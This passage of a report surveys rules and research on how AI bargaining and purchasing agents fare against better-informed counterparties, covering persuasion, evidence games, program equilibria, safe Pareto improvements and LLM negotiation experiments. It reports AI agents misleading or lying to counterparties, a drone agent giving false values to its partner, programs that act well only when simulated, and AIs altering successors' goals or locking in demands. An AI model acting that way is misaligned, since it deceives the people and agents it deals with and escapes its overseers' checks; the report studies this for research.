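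No rule beats the best quota on regret because any other rule lets the seller influence how often the agent buys. Suppose the agent would buy 40% of lots after full evidence and 10% after none. A seller that would rather sell 10%, perhaps because it is short of stock, would withhold its evidence. The agent doesn't know the seller's aims, so it has to allow for this possibility. Against such a seller, this rule does no better than a fixed 10% quota, under which the seller would have revealed its evidence. Bergemann and colleagues show that first asking the seller to report its aims and available tests doesn't help either.

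The result holds only if the seller cares at least slightly about the agent. Under a quota, a seller interested only in sales is indifferent between tests. The same quota remains optimal if the seller chooses the most helpful test, but if it chooses the least helpful, the best quota is zero. Since tests usually cost money, a seller with no other motive would probably run none. Some sellers also prefer to sell the agent their bad lots because other customers will take the good ones, so their aims depend on whether a lot is good. When the agent has to allow for every aim that depends on the facts in this way, Bergemann and colleagues again find that it should do whatever is best with the least evidence, which in the example means refusing every lot.

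A quota also depends heavily on the prior. If only one lot in ten is good, an agent with a 30% quota buys two bad lots for every good one, even with perfect information, and loses 0.1 per lot offered.

If the owner is sure that the seller always wants more sales, a cap is safer. The agent buys at most 30% of lots, and only at a posterior of 0.5 or more. With no evidence, it buys nothing. A seller that can reveal everything reaches the cap by telling the truth, so it gains nothing by slanting the evidence. If honest evidence would lead the agent to buy fewer than 30% of lots, the seller again has a reason to slant, but with a correct prior the agent's average payoff still cannot fall below 0.

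Bergemann and colleagues suggest quotas for people who take advice from AI systems. Training on human feedback can bias a model towards agreeable or confident answers, and the user doesn't know how strong the bias is or what the model could have found out. Committing to approve 5% of flagged transactions, for example, removes the reward for pushing approvals in general. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that their main result doesn't cover a bias that is stronger in some situations than others.

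### Rules that an opponent may know

A minimax rule is the probability distribution over actions that guarantees the agent its maximin value. The opponent gains nothing by learning the rule, because that value already accounts for the reply that is worst for the agent.

Suppose the purchasing agent gains 1 from each sound machine. The seller can hide a defect in the engine, which costs the agent 2, or in the body, which costs it 1. The agent has time to check only one, and the seller must repair any defect it finds. If the agent always checks the engine, the seller puts the defect in the body and the agent gets 0. If it always checks the body, it gets −1. If it checks the engine two thirds of the time, an engine defect leaves it with 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3, and a body defect leaves it with 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3. The agent averages 1/3 even if the seller has read the rule.

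As with the rock-paper-scissors robot, the guarantee fails if the seller can predict the random draws, and the agent then averages −1/3. The rule also earns less than the agent could get against an honest seller. If defects are accidents and nine in ten of them are in the body, the agent could average 0.8 by always checking the body, but the minimax rule still gives it 1/3. In a zero-sum game, the minimax payoff is the best the agent can expect against a capable opponent. In other games, following the rule may mean giving up substantial gains.

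Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, consider a judge who hears two better-informed parties, each of whom only wants to win. The judge announces in advance how each pair of arguments will affect the verdict. The two sides then play a zero-sum game over the verdict, so the judge can calculate how often the wrong side will win when both know the rule and play well.

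In their example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage mostly went with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 cases, 32 support one side and 8 the other, but the politician doesn't know which side has the 32. An economist on each side must submit four genuine cases. Both can do so, so the submissions alone don't show which side has more cases. But the politician can first publish a random ranking of all possible sets of four cases, then decide for whichever economist submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 cases has 35,960 sets to choose from and the one with 8 has only 70, so the side with 8 wins about 0.2% of the time. If each economist had to submit a single case, that side would win 20% of the time.

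The ranking, which is unrelated to wages, works because the side with more evidence has more chances to match an arbitrary requirement. The rule is therefore safe only if the side that is right has more arguments and the judge can check that each is genuine. For less regular problems, Heckett and Conitzer prove that even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

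### Assuming the worst about silence

When only one party is informed, the agent can treat that party's silence as a bad sign. Suppose a seller can prove a lot's grade or say nothing, but cannot lie. The grade, which is also the lot's value, is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the agent pays the value it expects. If every seller stayed silent, the agent would pay 1.5, so sellers with grades 2 and 3 do better by proving them. The remaining lots are worth 0.5 on average, so sellers with grade 1 prove theirs too, and only those with grade 0 have no reason to. Economists call this process unraveling, and Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015), in *Evidence Games*, trace it to work by Sanford Grossman, Paul Milgrom and others in the early 1980s.

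An agent can commit to valuing each lot as the worst one consistent with what the seller has proved. It then never overpays, however much the seller hides, and it doesn't need a prior. But it must know which facts matter and in which direction the seller wants to mislead it. In 1986 Milgrom and John Roberts showed that a buyer with this knowledge can learn all the relevant information from a single interested seller. They also found that when the buyer lacks this knowledge, competition between sellers with sufficiently opposed interests can partly make up for the gap.

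Scepticism hurts honest sellers that have no proof. Suppose eight lots in ten are good, but half of the good ones have lost their certificates. Of every ten lots, six are then uncertified, four of them good and two bad. Buying all the uncertified lots would earn the agent 0.2 per lot offered, but a sceptic refuses them.

### When commitment adds nothing

A less extreme rule weighs the innocent reasons for silence against the guilty ones. In the main example of Hart and colleagues, a dean wants to pay a professor what he is worth, and the professor wants as much as possible. Half of all professors have no evidence about their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Those with bad evidence hide it. The dean therefore pays 90 for good evidence and, for silence,

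(0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 30) / 0.75 = 50

The dean's average squared error is 150. It would be 225 if the dean took silence at face value and paid 60, and 450 if the dean assumed the worst and paid 30.

The dean cannot do better by committing to a salary scale in advance. To make professors reveal bad evidence, the scale would have to pay at least as much for it as for silence. But professors with bad evidence are worth less than those with none, so paying them more would move at least one salary further from its proper level than paying both groups the same. The best scale therefore pays both groups 50, as the dean would have done without committing.

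Hart and colleagues prove that this holds whenever four conditions are met. The informed party wants a higher reward whatever it knows. It can hide evidence but not forge it, and it can always reveal everything it has. The decision-maker's payoff has a single peak for any mix of types. Finally, telling the whole truth has a tiny advantage, so the informed party does so when hiding evidence would earn the same reward. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein had earlier studied listeners who can only accept or reject a request, and likewise found that the best rule a listener could commit to is also an equilibrium without commitment.

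A policy-committed agent in this position loses nothing by being predictable, because its rule prescribes the same action it would choose by reasoning afresh. Hart and colleagues also conclude that judges who may not hold a defendant's silence against him are bound to a worse rule than the one they would choose themselves.

The tiny advantage for the truth matters because evidence games can have several equilibria, including some in which nobody reveals anything. For typical payoffs, *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) reaches the same favourable outcome by ruling out equilibria that a group of sender types could profitably abandon together. But *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (2020) shows that an equilibrium with the truth advantage may not exist when the receiver has only finitely many actions, such as buying and refusing. Commitment may therefore still help a purchasing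 agent by settling which equilibrium the two sides play, even where it doesn't raise the best available payoff.

Commitment becomes more valuable when the informed party's aims depend on what it knows. In a variant from Hart and colleagues, half the professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and half have bad evidence and are worth 30. Those with bad evidence now want a salary close to 50, because a higher one would bring unwelcome duties. Without commitment, the dean learns nothing and pays everyone 45. If the dean can commit to paying 30 for bad evidence and 75 for silence, professors with bad evidence prefer 30 and reveal their evidence, and the average squared error falls from 225 to 112.5. The promise has to bind because the dean will then want to pay silent professors 60 instead of 75.

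The dean can improve on 75 by lowering it to 70, but below 70 professors with bad evidence would rather hide it. *The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) shows that when the other side has finitely many strategies, commitment has value only if a small change to the best rule can make the decision-maker's result jump abruptly, as in the dean's case. An agent whose commitment is valuable for this reason should choose a rule some distance from the point where the result jumps, because a small error about the counterparty's aims could eliminate the whole benefit.

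Selective evidence can leave a receiver with a less precise estimate even if the receiver corrects for the selection perfectly. In *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022), a sender holds many true observations and can pass on only one. If its preferences differ even slightly from the receiver's, it tends to choose an extreme observation. The receiver allows for this and isn't misled on average, but extreme observations can be a much less precise guide to the truth than typical ones. When extreme observations are common enough, the receiver can do better with a poorly informed sender who shares its preferences than with an expert who doesn't.

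### Looking less closely

An agent that cannot commit to how it will act may be able to limit what it sees. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) gives the example of an executive deciding whether to close a branch that is viable with probability 2/3. The branch manager knows whether it is viable and would like to invest only if it is, but cares more about keeping it open. If the executive could see the investment decision and acted on it, the manager of an unviable branch would copy the manager of a viable one. The executive would learn nothing and be right 2/3 of the time.

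Now suppose the executive sees only a middle manager's report. If the branch invests, the report is always "fine". If it doesn't, the report is equally likely to be "fine" or "bad". In a failing branch, the manager values the right investment decision (not investing) at 1 and staying open at 2. Investing brings 2 for certain, and not investing brings 1 plus an even chance of 2, which also averages 2, so the manager is willing to choose honestly. The executive closes the branch after "bad" and keeps it open after "fine", and is right in 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6 of cases.

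The executive could get the same result by committing to ignore half of the bad news, but would be tempted to break that commitment. With the coarse report, the executive has no such temptation, because "fine" means that the branch is probably viable. Whitmeyer proves that when the receiver has only two actions and doesn't care about the message for its own sake, the best coarse report does as well as full commitment, provided that the two sides play the equilibrium the receiver prefers.

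The design depends on knowing the manager's payoffs. If staying open were worth 3 instead of 2, managers of failing branches would find an even chance of exposure too high and go back to investing. The executive would then be right 2/3 of the time, the same as with no information. With a mistake about the payoffs, the executive loses only the benefit of the scheme, because she still acts on correct beliefs.

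### Keeping some discretion

Often the counterparty offers only claims that the agent cannot check. Iakovlev (2026) finds in *Adversarial Elicitation* that full commitment is surprisingly fragile in such cases. In one example, an auditor gives a bank a score between 0 and 1 and wants to give high scores only to banks with high standards. The bank always wants a high score but dislikes risk, valuing a score of s at √s.

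Suppose 40% of banks have high standards. An auditor who ignores what banks say gives them all a score of 0, which is right for 60% of them and earns the auditor 0.6. Under the best committed plan, a bank that claims high standards has a one-in-three chance of a perfect score and otherwise gets 0, while a bank that admits to low standards gets 1/9 for certain. Both options are worth 1/3 to the bank, so it has no reason to lie, and if every bank is truthful the auditor earns about 0.67.

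But the bank has no reason to tell the truth either. If all banks admit to low standards, the auditor earns about 0.58. If every bank lies, the auditor earns about 0.44, which is less than it would have earned by ignoring them. Iakovlev proves that committing fully to any plan can guarantee no more than the payoff without communication.

His remedy is to commit only partly. For example, a lender might use software for half of its applications and send the rest to a loan officer. Borrowers all want large loans and don't know which will decide. The software gives a full loan to anyone who claims to be strong and nothing to anyone who admits to being weak. The more likely the officer thinks it is that a borrower is strong, the more she lends, and she lends the full amount or nothing only when she is certain.

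Borrowers will use both messages only if the two are equally attractive. Those who say "strong" get a full loan from the software, so the officer must lend them nothing and give a full loan to those who say "weak". This is possible only if every borrower who says "weak" is strong and every borrower who says "strong" is weak. The officer understands this, so she decides every loan correctly.

The software gets every case wrong, so this version is useless as it stands. But the lender can give the software a larger share of cases and make its two responses more alike. At 99% automation, the two responses need to differ by only about 0.01 in value to the borrower. The small chance of meeting the officer keeps the messages informative, and the software can use them in nearly the same way as a fully committed plan would.

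Iakovlev calculates payoffs for an insurer facing three types of customer. The insurer gets about 0.21 without communication and 0.27 from the best full commitment if customers cooperate. Partial commitment guarantees about 0.23, except when customers reveal nothing about their type by all sending the same message, which no mechanism of this kind can prevent.

### The rules compared

The figures come from the examples above, and "result" means the average for the agent or decision-maker.

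| Rule | What the agent must know | Guaranteed result | Against which counterparties | Cost with honest parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at a posterior of t or more (t ≥ 0.5) | The prior, and how the evidence reached it | 0, or 0.3(2 − 1/t) if the seller wants sales and can prove anything | Any whose tests the agent understands | 0.2 per lot if t = 0.9 and the inspector is right nine times in ten |
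| 30% quota | The prior, and how to read each test | −0.12 | Any that cannot falsify tests | A loss of 0.12 per lot if they have no evidence |
| Minimax checking | The damage from each defect | 1/3 | Any that cannot foresee the agent's random choice | About 0.47 if defects are accidents, mostly in the body |
| Random ranking of arguments | Which arguments are genuine, and that the right side has more of them | The wrong side wins about 0.2% of the time | Two opposed parties | The same small error |
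| Assume the worst about anything unproved | What counts as proof, and which facts are bad | At least 0 | Any that cannot forge proof | 0.2 per lot if half of the good lots have lost their certificates |
| Weigh the reasons for silence | How often people lack evidence, and what each type is worth | Average squared error of 150 | Those who always want more and can hide evidence but not forge it | A professor without evidence gets 50 instead of 60 |
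| Coarse reports | The informant's payoffs | Right 2/3 of the time, and 5/6 in the best equilibrium | Informants with private aims the agent has judged correctly | Wrong in 1/6 of cases that full reports would have settled |
| Partial commitment | Both sides' payoffs | About 0.23, compared with 0.21 for ignoring all messages | Informants who don't all send the same message | About 0.04 less than full commitment |

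## Do conditional commitments and disclosure protect both sides?

If a purchasing agent fixes its rule first, the seller has to respond to it, and if the seller fixes its signal first, the agent has to respond. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information Bargaining* that Bayesian persuasion therefore gives the sender two advantages, knowing more and making the first proposal. They compare the one-shot case to an ultimatum game because the receiver can always ignore the signals. In an ultimatum game, one side proposes a deal and the other can only accept or refuse it.

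In the purchasing example, if the seller commits first, it sells 60% of lots and the agent earns 0 per lot. If the agent commits first, the seller sells 30% and the agent earns 0.3 per lot. The seller has the same information in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the order of commitment. If neither can commit first, they must bargain over how many bad lots the test may pass. The Nash solution gives an honest inspection. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution passes one in seven bad lots, so the seller sells 40% of lots and the agent earns 0.2 per lot.

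The seller can still profit from private information about itself. Suppose it falsely claims that another customer would take 30% of the lots if the talks failed. The Nash solution then moves to sales of 45%, and the agent's earnings fall from 0.3 to 0.15. Lin and colleagues rule out this lie by assuming that the receiver knows the sender's payoffs.

GPT-o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were also used to test the bargaining account. After the models passed a screening on problems with known answers, their solutions to persuasion problems supported the account. The models served as solvers rather than buyers, so the result is weak evidence of how well an AI buyer would bargain for itself.

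### Commitments that depend on the other side's

Neither side has to go first if each can make its commitment depend on the other's. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the everyday examples of price-matching clauses and legal contracts, which bind each party only if the other is bound too. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied the simplest version for software, in which each player submits a program to play on its behalf and each program can read the other's text.

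In one Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits a different program, Tennenholtz's program defects and that player gets at most 2, so neither has a reason to switch. The program is never the lone cooperator, unlike Ao and Wu's constrained AI.

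Tennenholtz proved that this works in every game, for any achievable payoffs that give each player at least its threat point, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on it. The threat point here is 2. The resulting equilibrium can be unfair. For example, it is also an equilibrium if the first player's program always cooperates and the second's cooperates half the time, with each backed by the same threat. The first player then gets 2 and the second gets 3.5. Whoever drafts the programs can therefore take the whole gain from cooperation.

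Requiring an identical text is also fragile, since two programs that behave alike but differ by a comma will defect against each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that run their opponents instead of comparing texts. An early example, from Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), cooperates outright with a small probability ε, which stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. Otherwise it simulates the other program's move against it and copies that move. Against a program that always defects it gets 2 − ε, so with ε at 1% it loses only 0.01. But an opponent that can tell a simulation from the real game can cooperate in the simulation and defect in the game, which leaves the simulating program with 1.

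### Disclosing only to a party that has bound itself

Tennenholtz's players all know which game they are in. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the idea to players with private information. In its main example, country 1 offers country 2 a share of some disputed territory, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1. A strong country 2 wins 80% of the time and a weak one 40%, so war is worth 0.7 to a strong country 2 and 0.3 to a weak one. Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that country 2 is strong.

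Offering 0.7 would always avoid war but leave country 1 with 0.3. If country 1 offers 0.3 instead, it keeps 0.7 when country 2 is weak and gets 0.1 from a war when country 2 is strong, for an average of 0.58. It therefore makes the low offer, and war follows whenever country 2 is strong. Both sides do worse in that war than they would under a peaceful split of 0.25 for country 1 and 0.75 for country 2.

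A strong country 2 could invite inspectors to show its strength, but they would also learn which of its two sites is weak. Suppose that if country 1 attacks the weak site, it gains 0.1 and country 2 loses 0.3, and that if it attacks the other site, it loses 0.2. Country 1 won't attack on a guess, but after an inspection it would offer 0.7 and attack as well, leaving country 2 with 0.4. A strong country 2 does better to keep its secret and fight, so the usual unraveling of private information doesn't happen.

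DiGiovanni and Clifton give each side a commitment device that fixes what that side will do and reveal, depending on the other side's device. Country 1's device could offer 0.75 to a country that proves it is strong and 0.3 to one that proves it is weak, and rule out a sneak attack. Country 2's device would admit inspectors only if country 1 had submitted that device. If both countries use these devices, there is no war. Country 1 averages 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.61, the strong type gets 0.75 instead of 0.7, and the weak type gets 0.3 as before.

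A weak country would like to pass for a strong one, but the inspection prevents it. In an earlier model by Forges, players could make conditional commitments but could not prove their private information, so an agreement had to make lying unprofitable. The agreement here would not meet that requirement. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that, with verified disclosure, an equilibrium can reach any achievable outcome that gives every type at least the payoff the other players could hold it to, including every efficient one. A player who submits a different device from the one the equilibrium calls for learns nothing and faces punishment.

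They also wrote a program that does this without requiring identical texts. Like Oesterheld's version, it cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, which leaves it slightly exploitable. A cheat can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of it when ε is 1% and 23% when ε is 10%. The program has no access to its depth in the chain of simulations, because a program with that information could behave well in the simulations but not in the real game.

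All this assumes that nobody can forge a disclosure, that the published code is the code that runs, and that reading the code doesn't reveal the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the two agents could inspect each other inside a sealed system. The system would release only what the commitments allow, and would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out more. They acknowledged in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency this requires, and that separately trained networks might be unable to read each other's commitments.

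Incomplete inspections would let country 2 exploit country 1 again. If country 2 can choose which bases the inspectors see, it can show its best units and get 0.75 even when it is weak. Country 1 then gets 0.25 regardless of country 2's strength, less than the 0.42 it would average by going to war. Country 2 is also at risk if the device only commits country 1 not to attack the weak point, because country 1 could still sell the location to somebody else.

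### Safe Pareto improvements

Two parties that could keep such promises may still disagree about what would happen without a deal, and each may expect to do well without one. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for changes to how the parties bargain that don't require them to settle this disagreement. A safe Pareto improvement leaves each party at least as well off as it would have been under the original bargaining, whatever the result of that bargaining would have been.

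In their example, two countries want the same desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it or hold back. If both send armies, the payoffs are:

| | Demand | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Hold back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country can also leave its army at home, but it then loses 5 to an armed opponent, which gains 5. So by default, both arm. If neither did, the payoffs would match the table, except that each country would get 1 if both made demands, because there would be no war.

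Banning armies alone isn't a safe improvement, because without the threat of war both commissions would demand the desert and each country would get 1, which is worse for a country that expected 2. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose banning armies and also instructing both commissions to bargain as if two demands still gave each country −3. The commissions then face the same payoffs as before and should make the same choices, but when both demand, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. If each commission demands a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average rises from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know how often the commissions will demand to see that the change is safe.

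The argument assumes that the commissions ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

It also assumes that each country can see the other's real instructions. If one country secretly tells its commission the true payoffs, the commission will always demand, because demanding is better whatever the other side does when there are no armies. Against an honest opponent that demands a quarter of the time, the cheat averages 1.75, while the honest country's average falls from 0.75 to 0.25. A country that disarms before verifying that its opponent has disarmed too risks losing 5. The instructions must therefore take effect only if both sides have given them.

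### Promises that observers can check afterwards

A commission's real goals are hard to inspect, especially when a government makes the decision itself. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025; final version 2026) considers only promises that an observer can check by watching what the players do.

The players might make promises that depend on each one's default, meaning what it would otherwise have done. In the desert case, they could agree that if both would have demanded, both will hold back. Each must then be able to reveal its default credibly, as it could if everyone knew, for example, that it had planned to follow the advice in a forthcoming paper. A country that can invent its default will always claim that it would have demanded, and will gain as much as the country that lied about its instructions.

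Token games don't have this weakness. Each player writes a move on paper, both reveal their moves together, and they carry out whatever they had agreed for that pair of moves. The players know the real payoffs and choose for themselves, so there are no hidden instructions to verify. But a token game can't safely improve a two-player game if two or more of its possible default payoffs are already efficient, meaning that one side can gain only at the other's expense. The desert example has three such payoffs, so a token game can't safely improve it.

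In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) also let players destroy some of their payoff or pay each other. They searched 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. The table combines those results with the three papers' proofs about how hard the search is. "Fast" means in polynomial time.

| Type of agreement | Finding one | Share of random games with one |
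|---|---|---|
| Give up certain actions | NP-complete | Not tested |
| Give representatives different goals | NP-complete | 6.4% |
| Token game | Fast | 9.0% |
| Token game, and players can destroy payoff | Fast | 10.6% |
| Token game, and players can pay each other | Fast | 46.3% |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because in 71% of the games it covers, only one player can gain. In others, several improvements are possible and the players prefer different ones. How much an improvement is worth to a player depends on what that player expects to happen by default, and a player can misstate that expectation too.

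Selling a stake to an outsider helps in the desert, where neither addition does. The countries agree that if both tokens are "demand", they will hold back instead and each pay 4 to the holder of a security. Each then ends up with 1 − 4 = −3, just as in the original clash, so the commissions' incentives don't change. An outsider who expects both tokens to be "demand" one time in sixteen will pay up to 0.5 for the security, since its holder would then receive 8. Splitting that 0.5 equally adds 0.25 to each country's average of 0.75.

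Since each country still loses 3 in a clash, neither gains by hiding its goals. The danger shifts to the outsider, who is making an ordinary bet and could buy a worthless claim from two countries that already know they won't clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also require that the players make no other commitments before the sale, since they could otherwise raise the price by making bad outcomes more likely. The outsider must have no influence over the game, because it profits from a clash.

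### Two demands for 60%

A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes a case in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but need time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has.

Suppose two AIs split a resource equally if neither locks in a demand, divide it 60 to 40 in favor of the one that locks in if only one does, and get nothing if both do. Each does better by locking in as long as the chance that the other has done so is below 20%. This is a commitment race, and conditional commitments don't automatically end it. Each AI could promise to withdraw its demand if it found an incompatible one, but the other could exploit that promise by demanding more, so each may prefer a demand it cannot withdraw. Center on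 Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* adds that being able to verify each other's code may make aggressive commitments more attractive by making them more credible.

One remedy is renegotiation, which *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) develops. Both AIs keep their demands, but each adds a clause that applies only if the other has one too. If the demands clash, each proposes less harmful outcomes, and they accept one that both proposed. Here they might settle for 40% each, which is what either would have got by giving in.

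Once the two demands are made, 40% each is clearly better than nothing. But an AI that expects the clause to apply no longer risks anything by demanding 60%, because it gets 40% whether it clashes or yields. So it gains by committing to 60% whenever there is any chance that the other side hasn't. If both would otherwise have held back, the clause lowers each share from 50% to 40%.

Each side will therefore want proof that the other would have made the same demand without the scheme. The Center distinguishes two tests. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not its counterpart joins. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the counterpart wouldn't join. Suppose an agent demands 60% from everyone but would have demanded 50% if it had known that nobody would join. That agent passes only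 the first test, and it can inflate its demand early and later present it as its original position. The Center hasn't settled whether the second test is necessary. In the 2024 framework, even the first requires each side to verify exactly how the other's program would have responded to programs it never faced.

Timing also matters for surrogate goals, another of the Center's examples. An AI gives its successor a new goal, which the successor cares about slightly more than the original one. Threats then target the new goal, and carrying them out harms nothing the original AI valued. This arguably works only if the AI adopts the new goal before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, an agent that loses nothing if the new threats are carried out will have set the demands. A developer's rule against an AI changing its values without human approval could also block the scheme if no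 human were available to approve it.

In the Center's informal experience, current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background. The Center plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without first considering alternatives like these.

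## Do AI agents lose to better-informed counterparties in experiments?

People and companies have begun to let language models bargain for them. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes Project Deal, in which about seventy Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace simulates a market in which customers' agents negotiate with businesses' agents.

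Liang and Xu (2026) note in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that the more capable agents in Project Deal sold for more and bought for less than the weaker ones. That finding is about ability; to study information separately, researchers use games in which they decide what each side knows.

### Haggling with someone who knows your limit

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had two copies of the same model haggle over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. For up to six rounds, both sides named a price and sent a message at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint. If they never reached a deal, both got 0. The seller's cost always came from the lower half of a price range and the buyer's limit from the upper half, so every pair could gain from trading.

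In some trials one side knew both figures, while the other knew only its own figure and the range for its opponent's. Theory for similar games predicts that the informed side will take most of the gain. With all five models, and 80 trials per condition, the uninformed side took more:

| Model | Informed seller | Uninformed buyer | Informed buyer | Uninformed seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 70% | 32% | 68% |
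| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 69% | 35% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 66% | 37% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 59% | 33% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 58% | 35% | 64% |

Some pairs total less than 100% because a few negotiations failed. The informed seller trailed by 41 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 18.5 with GPT-5.5. When both sides knew both figures, the splits were close to even.

The informed agents did try to use their information advantage. A judge model rated their honesty from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true, and they averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. A second judge model recorded outright lies more often, so the choice of judge affects the exact honesty scores, though not the prices.

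Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the result to each side's opening offers. An uninformed agent opens near the end of the range that favors it. About two thirds of its opening offers would leave the other side with a loss, compared with 5–7% when both sides have full information. It concedes more afterwards but still finishes ahead. The informed agent's opening offer is slightly less demanding than it would be under full information, and the agent then concedes more.

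For rice, the seller's cost lies between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's limit between $2.10 and $3.00. Suppose the true figures are $1.65 and $2.55, so a price of $2.10 would split the gains evenly. A typical uninformed buyer opens at about $1.38, which is below the seller's cost, while a typical informed seller asks for about $2.39. If both then concede by the average amounts in the study, they settle at about $1.96, which leaves the buyer with a gain of 59 cents and the seller with 31.

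The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that weakness is often a strength in bargaining. Ignorance works here much like a commitment to a tough position, because the uninformed buyer doesn't know that its opening bid is unreasonable, while the informed seller knows that a worthwhile deal exists and behaves as if it would rather settle. The messages matter less than the prices, since when the researchers removed the messages from trials with GPT-5.2, the uninformed buyer's lead fell by about half and the uninformed seller's lead hardly changed.

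Bargaining hard carried little risk in this game, since every pair could profit from a deal and had six rounds to find one. The uninformed agent also lacked less information than the purchasing agent in the earlier examples, who couldn't tell a good lot from a bad one. The uninformed agent didn't know the other side's limit, but it knew what the goods were worth to it and could avoid a loss by refusing any price beyond that.

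### Understanding the other side without profiting from it

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a similar failure in a more complicated negotiation. Two copies of the model Qwen3-235B bargained over ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. Each side's result was scored from 0 (equivalent to walking away) to 1 (its ideal contract). In some conditions, the prompt gave one or both sides a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each condition had 100 trials.

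Giving the list to the seller alone lowered the seller's average from 0.446 to 0.402 and raised the buyer's from 0.650 to 0.719. Each average has a standard error of just under 0.02, so the buyer's gain is clear but the seller's loss could be chance. The share of negotiations that failed also rose from 13% to 22%. The averages appear to cover only completed deals. If so, counting failures as 0 barely changes the buyer's average between the two conditions and lowers the seller's from 0.39 to 0.31, so the information helped neither side.

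Sellers did badly even though they understood the buyer. Cosentino and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found that informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. But sellers then moved towards what the buyer wanted without asking for anything in return. The final price depended far more on the first price anyone named than on how much either side cared about price.

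The researchers tried to fix this with a template that required agents to state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in exchange. The resulting deals were no more efficient, and the share of failed negotiations among informed pairs rose from 13% to 20%.

### Where private knowledge did pay

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, report a case in which the better-informed side gained more. A supplier with a cost of 40 negotiated for at most ten rounds with a purchaser who could pay up to 120, and the supplier spoke first. In a second version, the figures were 70 and 150. The supplier did best when it knew the purchaser's limit and also knew that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no alternative supplier. It then got 56% of the gap between its cost and the purchaser's limit in the first version and 68% in the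 second, at prices of about 85 and 124.

Partial knowledge had inconsistent effects. A vague hint of urgency slightly lowered the supplier's share in one version and raised it in the other. In the second version, firm knowledge of the urgency and the lack of alternatives led to almost no deals. Each group had only three runs, so much of this may be noise. The purchaser kept at least 32% of the gain, well above what it would have got by walking away, although Huang and colleagues call the outcome exploitation.

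Another of their experiments is closer to the case of the seller who controls the inspection reports. Two drones explore a grid, and only one can see what each location is worth. Each round, it reports the values of that round's targets to its partner, which has no other source for them. Both have instructions to put the team's score first and their own second. Over eight runs, 72 of the 128 values the informed drone reported were false.

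Most of the false reports were small. In one round, the informed drone reported a location worth 1 as worth 2, and a location worth 2 as worth 0. Its partner took the first location, and the informed drone took the second. The team scored 3, as it would have with honest reports, but the partner got 1 when it could have had 2. Unlike the haggling buyer, the partner did not know the value of what it was choosing, so it had no limit of its own to apply.

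Erdogan and colleagues vary both the length of the negotiation and which side starts. They tested ten models, mostly by having each model negotiate with a copy of itself. In the shortest version, one side names a price and the other accepts or rejects it. When the seller named the price, telling the seller alone about the buyer's limit raised the seller's average gain with all ten models. When the buyer named the price, the same knowledge either didn't help the seller or hurt it with nine of the ten.

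This makes sense, because a seller who can only say yes or no needs to know only its own cost. But the comparison is imperfect, because both sides in the baseline knew that a worthwhile price existed. When only one side learned the exact figures, the other side no longer knew this.

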